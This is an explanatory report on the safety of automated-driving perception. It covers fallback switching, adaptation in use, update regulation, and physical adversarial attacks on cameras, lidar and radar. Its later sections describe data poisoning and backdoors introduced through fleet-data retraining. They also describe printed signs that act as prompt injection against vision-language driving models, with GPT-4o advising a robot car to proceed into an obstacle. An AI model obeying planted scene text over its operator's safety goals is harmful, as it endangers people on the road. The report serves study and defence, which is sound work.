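The UN's first regulation for fully automated driving does not settle these questions. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, a UN working group lists remote assistance among the subjects the original version leaves out.

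### Switching to a simpler function

The car can switch to a simpler function instead of handing control to a person. In a simplex architecture, a complex function does the normal work, a simpler one with verified behaviour runs in reserve, and a small program switches between them. This design lets engineers use a neural network that they cannot fully verify, as long as they can verify the reserve function and the switch.

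The lidar program that Aslam and colleagues propose, which does not use machine learning, is a reserve function of this kind. After switching to it, the car can keep driving under restrictions, such as a lower top speed, or come to a controlled stop. The switch has not yet been tested, so it is unclear how well a car would handle it at speed.

Speed matters because a simpler function usually detects less. Suppose the reserve program can reliably detect obstacles up to 40 metres ahead, takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 8 m/s². The highest speed v at which it can still stop in time follows from

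0.3 × v + v² / 16 = 40

which gives about 23 m/s, or 83 km/h. At 130 km/h the car would need 92 metres. A switch at that speed would hand control to a program that cannot yet drive safely, so the car has to slow down before it can rely on the program. The reserve program also has to run all the time, because its tracker needs several frames to confirm an object.

### When to switch

A simple rule compares the expected cost of continuing with the cost of the fallback:

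switch if P × C > F

P is the probability that the complex function fails, C is the cost of such a failure, and F is the cost of the fallback. All three cover the same short period, and C and F use the same unit. If P is 0.001, C is 10,000 and F is 5, the expected cost of continuing is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. This is more than 5, so the car should switch to the fallback. The break-even probability is 5 / 10,000, or 0.0005.

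This version assumes that the simpler fallback function never fails. If it had a 0.0008 probability of failing in the same scene, its expected cost would be 0.0008 × 10,000 + 5 = 13, and the car should keep the complex function.

The harder problem is that nobody knows P well. If the estimate of 0.001 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected cost of continuing is anywhere between 1 and 100, and the rule leads to opposite decisions at the two ends. To show with 95% confidence that P is below 0.0005, engineers would need about 6,000 independent, comparable cases without a failure. They are unlikely to have that many for the rare scenes where the decision matters most.

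The rule also depends heavily on F. In the earlier example of a monitor that checks ten frames a second, a little under 1% of the alarms were real. With C at 10,000, each alarm therefore carries an expected loss of about 94. If F is 5, the car should switch at every alarm, or once every ten seconds. That might be tolerable if the fallback were a slight reduction in speed, but 5 is far too low if the fallback is a sudden stop on a motorway. If F is 200, the car should ignore every alarm.

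A sudden stop is risky because the vehicle behind may hit the car. If a car brakes fully at 130 km/h and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, that driver must have been at least 54 metres back to avoid a collision, even with equally good brakes. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² gives the driver behind more time, but the car then needs 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop, and its perception may be unreliable throughout. Designers therefore often prefer a fallback in steps, in which the car increases its distance to the car ahead, slows down, moves to the shoulder if the sensors show that it is free, and stops there.

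The car should also not switch back as soon as the alarm ends. If the estimated probability hovered around 0.0005, the car would alternate between the two functions. Requiring the probability to stay below a lower limit before the car switches back, for example below 0.0001 for ten seconds, prevents this.

### Who may change the weights

Limiting a model's authority makes its errors less harmful but doesn't stop the model from making them. Removing the errors requires a person or an automated process to change the model's weights.

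| Approach | Who tests the change | How fast it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No change to test | Never | Performance falls as the world changes |
| Central retraining and over-the-air update | The carmaker, before release | Weeks or months | One bad update reaches many cars |
| Adaptation in the vehicle | Nobody, unless the car has its own check | Seconds or minutes | Cars differ, and errors can build up |

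With fixed weights or central updates, every car with the same software version has the same model, so engineers can learn about all of them from a test result or a failure in one car. If cars adapt by themselves, each car in a fleet of half a million may soon have a slightly different model. An engineer investigating a crash would then need the exact weights the car was using at the time, which it may already have overwritten.

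### How a model adapts while driving

Adaptation in use, which researchers call test-time adaptation, has to work without labels. One method corrects for a change in the general appearance of the images. Many networks contain layers that rescale their internal values with a mean and a standard deviation from the training data:

rescaled value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a value had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a pedestrian produces a 12. The rescaled value is 1. At dusk, all the values halve and the same pedestrian produces a 6. With the stored mean and standard deviation, the rescaled value is −2, which may not resemble anything the later layers have learned. If the car calculates a new mean and standard deviation from recent images, it gets 5 and 1, and the rescaled value is 1 again.

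Another method adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more certain. It measures uncertainty with the entropy of the class probabilities p_k:

H = −Σ_k p_k × log p_k

After each batch of images, the software adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower H, the entropy of the model's predictions, which is lower when the model is more confident. With two classes, H is 0.69 if the model gives each a probability of 50% and 0.33 if it gives one of them 90%. To limit the damage from a bad adjustment, developers often let the software change only a few scaling weights.

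Both methods are best suited to changes in P(x), such as dusk, where the objects stay the same but look different. They cannot teach the model that a round sign with the number 50 now means miles per hour, because no image contains that information. Researchers can check on an annotated dataset whether the adaptation improved the model, but this check is not possible in traffic, where the images have no annotations.

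The entropy method lowers uncertainty whether or not the model is right. If the model gives a pedestrian beside a lamp post a 60% probability of being a pole and 40% of being a pedestrian, the next update raises the probability of "pole". The next frame shows nearly the same scene, so the update after that raises it again. At ten frames a second, the model in a car waiting at a red light can reinforce the same error 300 times in half a minute. The rescaling method has a similar weakness. If the car spends that time behind a white lorry, the new mean reflects the lorry rather than the street.

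Developers slow this drift by using a running average of the weights to produce the targets for adaptation:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × latest weights

With ten updates a second, the original weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 seconds, but only 0.25% after ten minutes. Averaging therefore protects against a few bad frames, but not against a long drive in fog. A more reliable safeguard is to return to the released weights regularly, such as each time the car starts. The car can also run the released model alongside the adapted one and discard the changes when the two differ too much. Running both takes about twice the computing power.

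### A better average can hide new errors

Central retraining avoids most of this, because engineers can test the new model on labelled data before any customer uses it. They can still overlook new errors if they compare only averages.

Suppose accuracy rises from 96% to 97% on a test set of 10,000 cases. The old model made 400 errors and the new one makes 300. The update may have fixed 100 cases and broken none, or it may have fixed 250 and broken 150 others. In the second scenario, half of the new model's errors are ones the old model did not make.

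A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

NFR = number of negative flips / number of all cases

or 1.5% in this example. The accuracy gain equals the share of fixed cases minus the NFR, so the gain alone cannot reveal the NFR. Here it could be anything from 0% to 3%.

A retrained model gets some images wrong that the old model got right. These errors, called negative flips, arise because training adjusts weights that the model uses for all images. If engineers add thousands of rainy scenes, the weight changes that help the model find a blurred pedestrian may also change its response to a child beside a hedge in sunlight. Even retraining on the same data with a different random starting point changes some answers. Developers can reduce negative flips by penalising the new model when it departs from the old model's correct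 answers, but too strong a penalty also keeps the new model from improving.

Negative flips can do more harm than the fixes do good, even when there are fewer of them. The 250 fixed cases might be distant parked cars, and the 150 broken ones pedestrians at night. Drivers also learn where their car has difficulty, and an update makes some of that knowledge wrong. Other software may also depend on how the old model behaved. If the new model draws slightly wider boxes around parked cars, the planner may brake at gaps the car used to drive through.

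Engineers need to count flips in more detail for an object detector than for a model that gives one answer per image. They first match the boxes of both models to the same annotated objects, then count flips separately for missed objects, false positives and large position errors. They should also break the counts down by weather, light and distance.

### Regression tests, shadow runs and staged release

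A regression test runs a new version on cases that earlier versions handled correctly, including failures that engineers have already fixed. For some cases, such as a pedestrian directly ahead, a carmaker can block the release after a single negative flip (a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong). The test cases must stay out of the training data, or the test will only show that the model has memorised them. The test also needs enough cases, because even if 300 independent rainy-night scenes produce no negative flip, the true rate in such scenes could still be 1%.

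Saeeda and Abraham (2026) concluded in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* that updates to models and software can outpace the checks on them, leaving a backlog of behaviour that nobody has fully verified. New sensors add to the backlog because the software that fuses their data needs recalibration. The findings come from interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish automotive industry, between March and June 2025. The interviews show how such a backlog arises, but not how large it is or whether it has caused accidents.

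After the regression tests, the carmaker can run the new model in shadow mode alongside the released one. To count negative flips, annotators need to label only the cases where the two models disagree, roughly 400 instead of 10,000 in the example above.

In a staged release, the carmaker sends the update first to a small share of the fleet. If 5,000 of 500,000 cars receive it and each drives 30 km a day, they cover 2.1 million km in two weeks. A fault in the update that occurs once per million km has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in that time. If the whole fleet received the update at once, the same fault would occur about 15 times a day. A fault that occurs once per 10 million km has a 19% chance of appearing in the first stage, so that stage will probably miss it.

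The first cars to receive an update should come from different climates and regions. A release that goes well in July gives little evidence of how the model will perform in snow. When the update corrects a dangerous fault, however, each week of delay leaves the remaining cars with it, so the carmaker has to weigh known harm against possible new harm.

If the new version performs worse, the carmaker can roll back to the old one. This is quick if the car keeps the old version in a second area of its memory. But rolling back also restores the errors that the update had fixed, and the old weights may no longer work with a planner or tracker that changed in the same update. Engineers therefore have to test the rollback and keep compatible versions of these components together as a set.

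### What UN Regulation 156 requires

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) governs vehicle software updates, whether by cable or over the air, in countries that apply it. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. The certificate is valid for up to three years, and the approval authority can withdraw it. The authority assesses these procedures through audits and interviews, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new approvals of whole vehicle types since July 2024.

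The regulation's definitions do not mention neural networks, but "software" includes digital data as well as instructions, and an update includes a change of configuration parameters. On a plain reading, a file with new model weights is therefore a software update even if the program code is unchanged.

Take a carmaker that has retrained its pedestrian detector for rainy nights. Before release, it has to:

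- identify the old and new versions, with a checksum or similar value that reveals any alteration;
- find out which other systems depend on the detector, such as emergency braking;
- confirm that the update is compatible with the hardware and software of each car that is to receive it;
- assess whether the update affects an approved system and whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle;
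- document the purpose of the update and confirm that it has passed its tests.

If the change requires a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must also change the software identification number (RXSWIN) where the vehicle type uses one. This number links the software to the approval, so an inspector can check whether a car has the approved version.

The question about existing test results is the difficult one because new weights can change the output for any image, including images from the original approval test. With ordinary code, an engineer can often show that a change affects only one part of the program. The regulation leaves the question about test results to the manufacturer, under the authority's supervision, and sets no limit for accuracy or negative flips.

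The car must have enough power to finish installing an over-the-air update, and the manufacturer must prevent driving during the installation if that would be unsafe. The user must be able to find out beforehand what the update is for and which functions it changes. If the update needs skilled work, such as recalibrating a sensor, it may proceed only with a qualified person present or in control of the process.

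After a failed or interrupted update, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. This duty covers only the installation, so it does not require a rollback if new weights install correctly but the model then misses more cyclists. The regulation also does not prescribe shadow runs or staged release. It does require protection against tampering with the update, but that does not help if an attacker has already manipulated the training data.

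The regulation is poorly suited to models that adapt while driving. It defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, and such a model receives no package. Yet its weights would soon differ from the version on record, so their checksum would no longer match. A manufacturer could perhaps seek approval for the adaptation procedure, with fixed limits on how much the weights may change, but the regulation gives no method for testing such limits.

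The rules are still changing. The UN forum adopted a revised version, the 01 series of amendments, in November 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a further plan to add software identification to the separate regulations on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver control assistance. Manufacturers would have to tell the testing body which hardware and software influence a system's performance. For a system that relies on a perception model, this would presumably include the model's weights.

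### Chinese rules on updates to driver assistance

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approval, recalls and over-the-air updates for cars with combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. According to the law firm CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, the notice is meant to tighten the administration of these cars.

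A more concrete draft from August 2025 would forbid companies to send out an update without first filing it with the authorities, to release software without thorough testing, or to use an update to conceal a defect, according to Yicai Global's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*. Under such a filing rule, a carmaker would have to report new weights for a pedestrian detector even if it believed that the old approval tests still applied. The ban on concealment addresses the risk that a company could use staged updates to correct a dangerous fault without declaring it.

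A mandatory Chinese safety standard for level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers single-lane, multi-lane and route-navigation systems. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists data recording and user training among the standard's subjects. In 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China had level 2 functions, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026).

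*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists a separate mandatory standard for levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, which applies from July 2027. The guide's compiler prepared it with language models and advises readers to consult the official texts. The guide also lists a Chongqing law, in force since November 2026, that covers software updates and remote takeover by a safety officer, and a national draft from October 2026 on how manufacturers must validate software functions. In August 2026 four national agencies began a one-year campaign to check, among other things, whether carmakers have adequately tested their driver assistance and automated driving functions and whether their advertising matches what the cars can do.

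## How attackers can mislead cameras, lidar and radar

In an adversarial attack, someone changes a scene or a sensor signal to make the model err. Miss rates and fleet statistics describe chance errors, but an attacker can use a weakness that ordinary traffic exposes once in 100 million kilometres to cause an error every time a car passes a chosen place.

### Knowledge, access and goal

Researchers define an attacker by knowledge, access and goal. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the system and can at most submit images and observe the results. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as which lidar a robotaxi carries.

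Researchers use the terms "grey-box" and "black-box" differently. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of altered traffic signs, classifies an attack prepared on one model and used on another as grey-box. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls it black-box.

An attacker may have access to the scene, the sensor signal or the training data. Anyone can put up a poster beside a road, but sending false signals into a sensor takes equipment and a line of sight.

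An attacker may try to hide a real object (a hiding attack), create a false one (an appearing attack) or change an object's apparent position. Even small shifts can mislead the planner. If an attack shifts the detected position of a parked car sideways by 10 cm per frame, at ten frames a second, the tracker estimates a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The planner then predicts that the car will be 2 metres further over in two seconds, possibly in the lane.

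### What a physical attack maximises

An attacker with full knowledge reverses the logic of training, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the image to increase the error. Tiny changes can add up because they all push the output the same way. Take a simple model that multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the score moves by

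1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.016. This is one reason ordinary dirt on a sign rarely has the effect of a deliberate pattern.

In a physical attack, the change also has to work in the images that a moving car records. The attacker therefore looks for the change δ that gives the largest average error:

maximise over δ in S: E_t [ L( f( t(x, δ) ), y ) ]

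- x is the original scene and y is the correct output, such as "stop sign".
- δ is the attacker's change, and S is the set of changes the attacker can make, for example within a limited area and with printable colours.
- t is one set of viewing conditions, meaning distance, angle and light. The image of the changed scene under these conditions is t(x, δ).
- f is the perception model.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from y.
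- E_t is the average over all viewing conditions, weighted by how likely each one is.

For an appearing attack, the attacker instead picks a false output and minimises the average loss against it. Researchers call this averaging "expectation over transformation".

Designing an attack to work on average across many images makes it weaker in any single view but more reliable in new ones. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *CHAI*, using signs that mislead a drone's choice of landing site. Signs tailored to individual images succeeded on 84% of those images but only 48% of new ones. Signs designed for many images at once succeeded on 73% of those images and 71% of new ones.

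### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Carmakers keep their models' weights secret, so an attacker usually prepares the attack on a surrogate, a different model that is freely available. The attack "transfers" if it also works on the carmaker's model.

The simple model with 1,000 pixels shows how this is possible. If the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 60% of the pixels, the changes push the target's score in the harmful direction on 60% of pixels and in the opposite direction on 40%. This leaves 20% of the full effect, or 0.1, which is still about six times the typical effect of random changes. Real networks are far more complicated, and there is no widely accepted explanation of why adversarial changes work, according to Ji and colleagues. But models trained on similar images probably learn similar cues, and an attack on a shared cue can mislead all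 of them.

Ma and colleagues found evidence of such a cue when they generated images based on a stop sign, leaving out one feature at a time. Without the word "STOP", a detector still reported a stop sign in 82% of cases, but people recognised only 19% of the images as stop signs. Without the usual shape, the figures were 62% and 35%. The detector apparently relied more on the shape, and people more on the word.

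Attacks vary widely in how often they work on detectors other than the one they were prepared on. In a digital test with 1,000 composed scenes, an older attack prepared on the detector YOLOv3 succeeded in 98.6% of cases on that model but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on seven others. The attack by Ma and colleagues, prepared on YOLOv5, succeeded in 82% of cases on that model and in 42% to 100% on the other seven. Its lowest rate, 42%, was on DETR, but it reached 99% on the same detector in an outdoor test in sunshine from straight ahead, so success also depends heavily on the test conditions.

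### Altered signs and road surfaces

A pattern on a sign, vehicle or road can interfere with how the camera model detects or classifies objects. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but like traffic signs to a detector. They printed these as posters and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, at several angles. The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector detected the false sign.

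| False sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The average was 83.3%. These results are for the detector alone, YOLOv5, which the researchers had also used to design the images. They also tested two production cars, judging success by what the car displayed. The disguise was only partly convincing. Of 121 people surveyed, 21% took the pictures for real signs, and 41% thought such pictures were likely to appear in daily life.

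Ji and colleagues altered only the edges of real signs, because drivers look mainly at the number or symbol in the middle. Their best success rate was 90%. Their models only classify an image of a single sign, so they are easier to attack than a full system that must also find the sign in the street and track it.

A pattern on the road surface can make the lane model detect a line in the wrong place. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace how this error can lead the planner to steer the vehicle off the road.

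The attacker has to leave a printed pattern in place, where people can notice and remove it. The pattern also does not change as the car approaches, so it must work at every distance that matters. A false speed limit may fail if the car compares signs with a map.

### Light and sound aimed at the camera

An attacker can project a pattern onto a sign, road or vehicle. This makes the same perception steps fail as a printed pattern does, but the attacker can switch the projector off and leave no trace. Some attacks project the pattern in short bursts to avoid anomaly checks.

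Daylight is the main limit on attacks that project light onto road signs. Ma and colleagues measured about 80 lux at their test site at night and 18,000 lux in sunshine. A projector that adds 80 lux to a sign would double its illumination at night but raise it by only 0.4% in the sun. Ji and colleagues also mention the cost of the equipment.

Light aimed at the lens disrupts the capture of the image, before the model processes it. Zhang and colleagues list attacks with strong light, lasers and infrared light, which people cannot see but some cameras record. The distorted image can make the model misread a traffic light, detect an object that is not there or misjudge distance. Sound waves can also disturb a camera and distort its image. In all these attacks, the attacker has to reach a small target on a moving car and has limited control over the resulting error. Spoiling an image is easier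 than making the model report a particular object in a particular place.

### False and missing lidar returns

A lidar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar sensor cannot automatically tell its own reflected pulse from a similar pulse sent by someone else. An attacker can exploit this to add false points or overwrite real ones. Because the error begins in the raw measurement, even a perfect lidar model would receive a false scene. The detector may then report a nonexistent vehicle or miss a real one.

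The attacker's timing has to be precise, because an error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false point by 3 metres. Zhang and colleagues describe further limits, including the narrow angle an attacker can cover, the small number of false points and bad weather. Newer lidars also vary their pulses or check the timing. Creating a false object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors, so a vehicle is less likely to stop suddenly for a false car directly ahead than early demonstrations suggested. An attack using a false moving object further away is more feasible, because the software may predict that the object will cross the vehicle's path.

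Lidar also helps many automated vehicles determine their own position. The software compares the latest scan with a map or earlier scans and looks for the position that gives the best match. Buildings on all sides fix the position well. In an open area, a single building may provide most of the information about one direction. In simplified form,

position error = disturbance / strength of the constraint

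If an attacker removes that building's points and the constraint becomes a hundredth as strong, the same small disturbance causes an error 100 times as large.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this principle to find vulnerable places along a route. In simulation, removing points from a place chosen by their method caused an average error of 14.1 metres, compared with 1.1 metres for a randomly chosen place. They then attacked a moving ground vehicle outdoors and measured the error in its estimated position with three localisation algorithms.

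| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Adding false points | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The main result, errors above 4.2 metres in all three algorithms, therefore applies only to attacks that remove points. Even an error of 2.8 metres is far more than a car can tolerate. Nagata and colleagues cite earlier work in which a shift of 0.29 metres on a local road was enough for a car to touch the lane line. Adding points had generally been the stronger attack in simulation, but outdoors the equipment could add points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers.

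The test conditions favoured the attacker. The vehicle followed a known route, its lidar range was limited to 50 metres, and it located itself by lidar alone. Many automated cars also use satellite positioning and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Nagata and colleagues recommend adding such sensors in vulnerable places, but did not test how much this would reduce the error.

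### Mirrors

An attacker can mislead a lidar with a mirror, without sending any signal. Suppose a pulse travels 10 metres to a mirror, continues 6 metres to a wall and returns by the same path. The lidar calculates positions as if pulses travel in a straight line, so it records a point 16 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses to the ground or the sky.

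Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects on a Kia Soul EV running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They ran the tests in a closed car park, and the car travelled at about 8 km/h when it was moving. In the hiding test, the car stood still with a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone disappeared from the lidar data at every mirror angle they tried, and Autoware's map showed free space where the cone and mirror stood.

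In the appearing test, the reflection from a small mirror area produced an object of unknown type. With larger areas, the detector classified the object as a car with 65% and then 74% confidence. When Autoware was driving, the false object made the vehicle stop, in some trials abruptly because it appeared only at close range. Yahia and colleagues also reported a rear-end collision, but only in simulation, where a following vehicle reacted too late.

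The low speed matters because the reflection appears in only some lidar scans, and a slower car gives the lidar time for more of them. A car takes nine seconds to cover 20 metres at 8 km/h but only 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, so a lidar that scans ten times a second would record about 90 scans at the lower speed and 14 at the higher speed. The attacker also needs a suitable surface for the mirror to reflect, and a camera may show that no car is there.

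### False radar echoes

Radar calculates distance from the delay of an echo and speed from the change in its frequency. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) divides attacks on automotive radar into jamming and spoofing. In jamming, the attacker sends noise in the radar's frequency band, so the receiver cannot pick out real echoes. In spoofing, the attacker imitates an echo to create a false object or change the apparent distance or speed of a real one.

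An attacker's signal has an advantage over a radar echo because it travels only one way. If the distance doubles, the attacker's signal falls to a quarter of its strength, while the echo from a small object falls to a sixteenth. Zhang and colleagues still name distance as a limit, especially for hiding attacks, which must overwhelm the receiver. To imitate an echo, the attacker has to know the radar's waveform or estimate it from earlier transmissions. The attacker also needs precise control to give a false object a believable direction, and a continuous series of consistent signals to make it appear to move. A successful attack could have serious effects because radar often supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings.

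### How poisoned field data could enter retraining

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data and so does not have to interfere with a sensor later. A backdoor is a form of data poisoning that makes the model err only when a particular mark is in view. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, includes both in its survey of threats to the data and training of autonomous systems.

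Suppose that in 200 of a million training images, pedestrians with an unusual mark on their clothes are labelled as background. These images make up only 0.02% of the data, but they are the network's only examples of the mark. The new model may perform normally in every regression test because no test image contains the mark.

The process that selects a fleet's clips for annotation can increase the share staged by an attacker. For example, an attacker might stage scenes that account for 50 of the 100,000 clips uploaded in a day, or 0.05%. If the software flags all 50 as unusual and includes them in the 1,000 clips that annotators review, their share rises to 5%.

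Staged scenes alone do little harm, and may even improve the model, if annotators label the pedestrians correctly. The danger is greater if the company uses an existing model to label clips automatically. A hiding attack that fools this model leaves the pedestrian out of the labels, so the next model learns to ignore her. An attacker could also tamper with recordings in the car, during the upload or at a labelling contractor. A model that adapts while driving is more vulnerable because it learns from scenes that no annotator has checked.

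An outsider who stages scenes has little control over the outcome because they cannot see which clips the company selects, how it labels them or when it trains the next model.

### When text in the scene acts as an instruction

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. In DriveLM, for example, the model answers a series of questions about six camera images, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, and then a question about what the car should do. An ordinary detector classifies a sign by its appearance, but a vision-language model can also read any words on it and may follow them as if they came from its operator. The model could therefore misinterpret what the words mean for the car even when the camera image is accurate and it detects every object.

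Burbano and colleagues tested DriveLM on recorded images with two models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5. They optimised the wording and appearance of signs, then added the signs to images not used in the optimisation. With GPT-4o, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer in 82% of cases, compared with 2% without a sign. With InternVL2.5, it did so in 51% of cases, compared with 33% without a sign, an increase of only 18 percentage points.

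The researchers also placed printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. They scored the model's answers to photos from the car's camera, with stopping as the correct answer.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% | 42% |

The figures are the share of answers that told the robot to proceed. In one case, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but still concluded that it was safe to move because of the sign. The photos without a sign also lacked the object that carried it, so the words were not the only difference. Photos with a blank sign would have been a better comparison.

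Burbano and colleagues call their attacker black-box, but they assume the attacker knows the instructions given to the model, which is partial knowledge. The sign also has to be readable from the car, and the same word can succeed in one colour and fail in another. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) examines how text size, rotation, blur and contrast affect such attacks.

Misleading text is a problem for vision-language models in general. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text in images reduced the accuracy of 99 models by 26% on average. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) considers text that makes a robot's model reason for longer rather than give a particular answer. In a car, this delay would lengthen the stopping distance.

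The driving results in *CHAI* come from recorded images and a small robot, not from a full-size car. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. A car could also have an emergency brake that works without the language model and would still stop for the obstacle.

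## When an attack changes what the vehicle does

An attack has model-level success if it changes a perception model's output, and system-level success if it changes what the vehicle displays or does. Success rates at the two levels can differ widely. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time could still fail to affect the driving when the test included tracking, planning and control.

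### What happens to an error after detection

Several parts of the software can weaken an error or make it worse.

| Part | How it can absorb an error | How it can amplify an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Keeps a real object through a few missed frames | Keeps a false object through frames in which the attack fails |
| Sensor fusion | Another sensor contradicts the false result | The attacked sensor's result prevails |
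| Sign memory | Keeps a real sign after a brief detection | Keeps a false sign after a brief detection |
| Prediction and planning | Ignore objects that do not affect the car's path | Brake for a distant false object that seems about to cross the path |

An attack might hide a parked car in 90% of frames. At 30 frames a second, the model would still detect the car about three times a second. If the detections are evenly spaced, there are nine missed frames between them. A tracker that tolerates nine consecutive misses keeps tracking the car, while one that tolerates only five repeatedly loses it. The same attack can therefore fail on one vehicle and succeed on another, even if both use the same perception model.

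### Three published attacks on four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four production car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers did not name the models, under an agreement with the manufacturers.

The researchers studied hiding attacks that use stickers on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gives five pairs of car and sign. For each pair, they tried three attacks from the literature (RP2, SIB and FTE), each prepared on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They ran each of the resulting 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations three times.

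The tests took place on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove at 5 mph (8 km/h). An attack counted as successful if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign while passing it. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs in every run.

| Attack | Success on other models in the original paper | Success on the production cars |
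|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, made up of all three runs for two combinations, and failed in every run for the other 28. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the car that recognised both sign types. They used RP2 prepared on Faster R-CNN and SIB prepared on YOLOv5. Neither affected the other car that recognised stop signs. FTE had the best record in the original papers, including a success on an unidentified production car, but it failed in all 30 of its runs.

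The researchers had to rebuild the three attacks because the original code was not public. On the original test models, their versions succeeded about as often as the published ones or more often, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. A map cannot have helped the cars either, because the signs stood on the roof only for the test.

With only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing every time. But no combination had mixed results, as some would have if many of the attacks worked half the time.

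Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales of five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four brands. They also judged success only by what the car displayed, so the test does not show that any car would have driven through a stop sign.

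### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers tested how long the cars store a detected sign. They showed an unaltered sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every run. They either displayed the speed limit as they passed the empty spot or kept the stop sign on the display until they passed it.

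The longest wait tested was sixty seconds, so the cars may keep a sign in memory for longer. Object tracking typically keeps an undetected object for at most three seconds. These cars instead appear to store the sign with its position and delete it only after passing that position. This is useful in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may block the view of a sign just before the car reaches it.

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every chance the car has to detect the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose a car has m chances to detect and store a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance i with probability p_i. If the chances are independent, the probability of system-level success is

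hiding attack: p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m

appearing attack: 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_m)

The number of chances is

m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign.

A hiding attack has to succeed at every chance, so one that works 90% of the time at each of ten chances succeeds overall only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack has to succeed only once, so one that works just 10% of the time at each of ten chances succeeds overall 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If both attacks have the same probability at each chance, the appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed overall, because succeeding every time is one of the ways to succeed at least once. With five chances and a probability of 50% at each, the hiding attack succeeds in 3% of passes and the appearing attack in 97%.

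Wang and colleagues also applied the first formula to attacks on research models that the attacker knows fully. They measured the attacks outdoors at up to 30 metres, then calculated the success rate against a car with a sign memory travelling at 25 to 35 mph.

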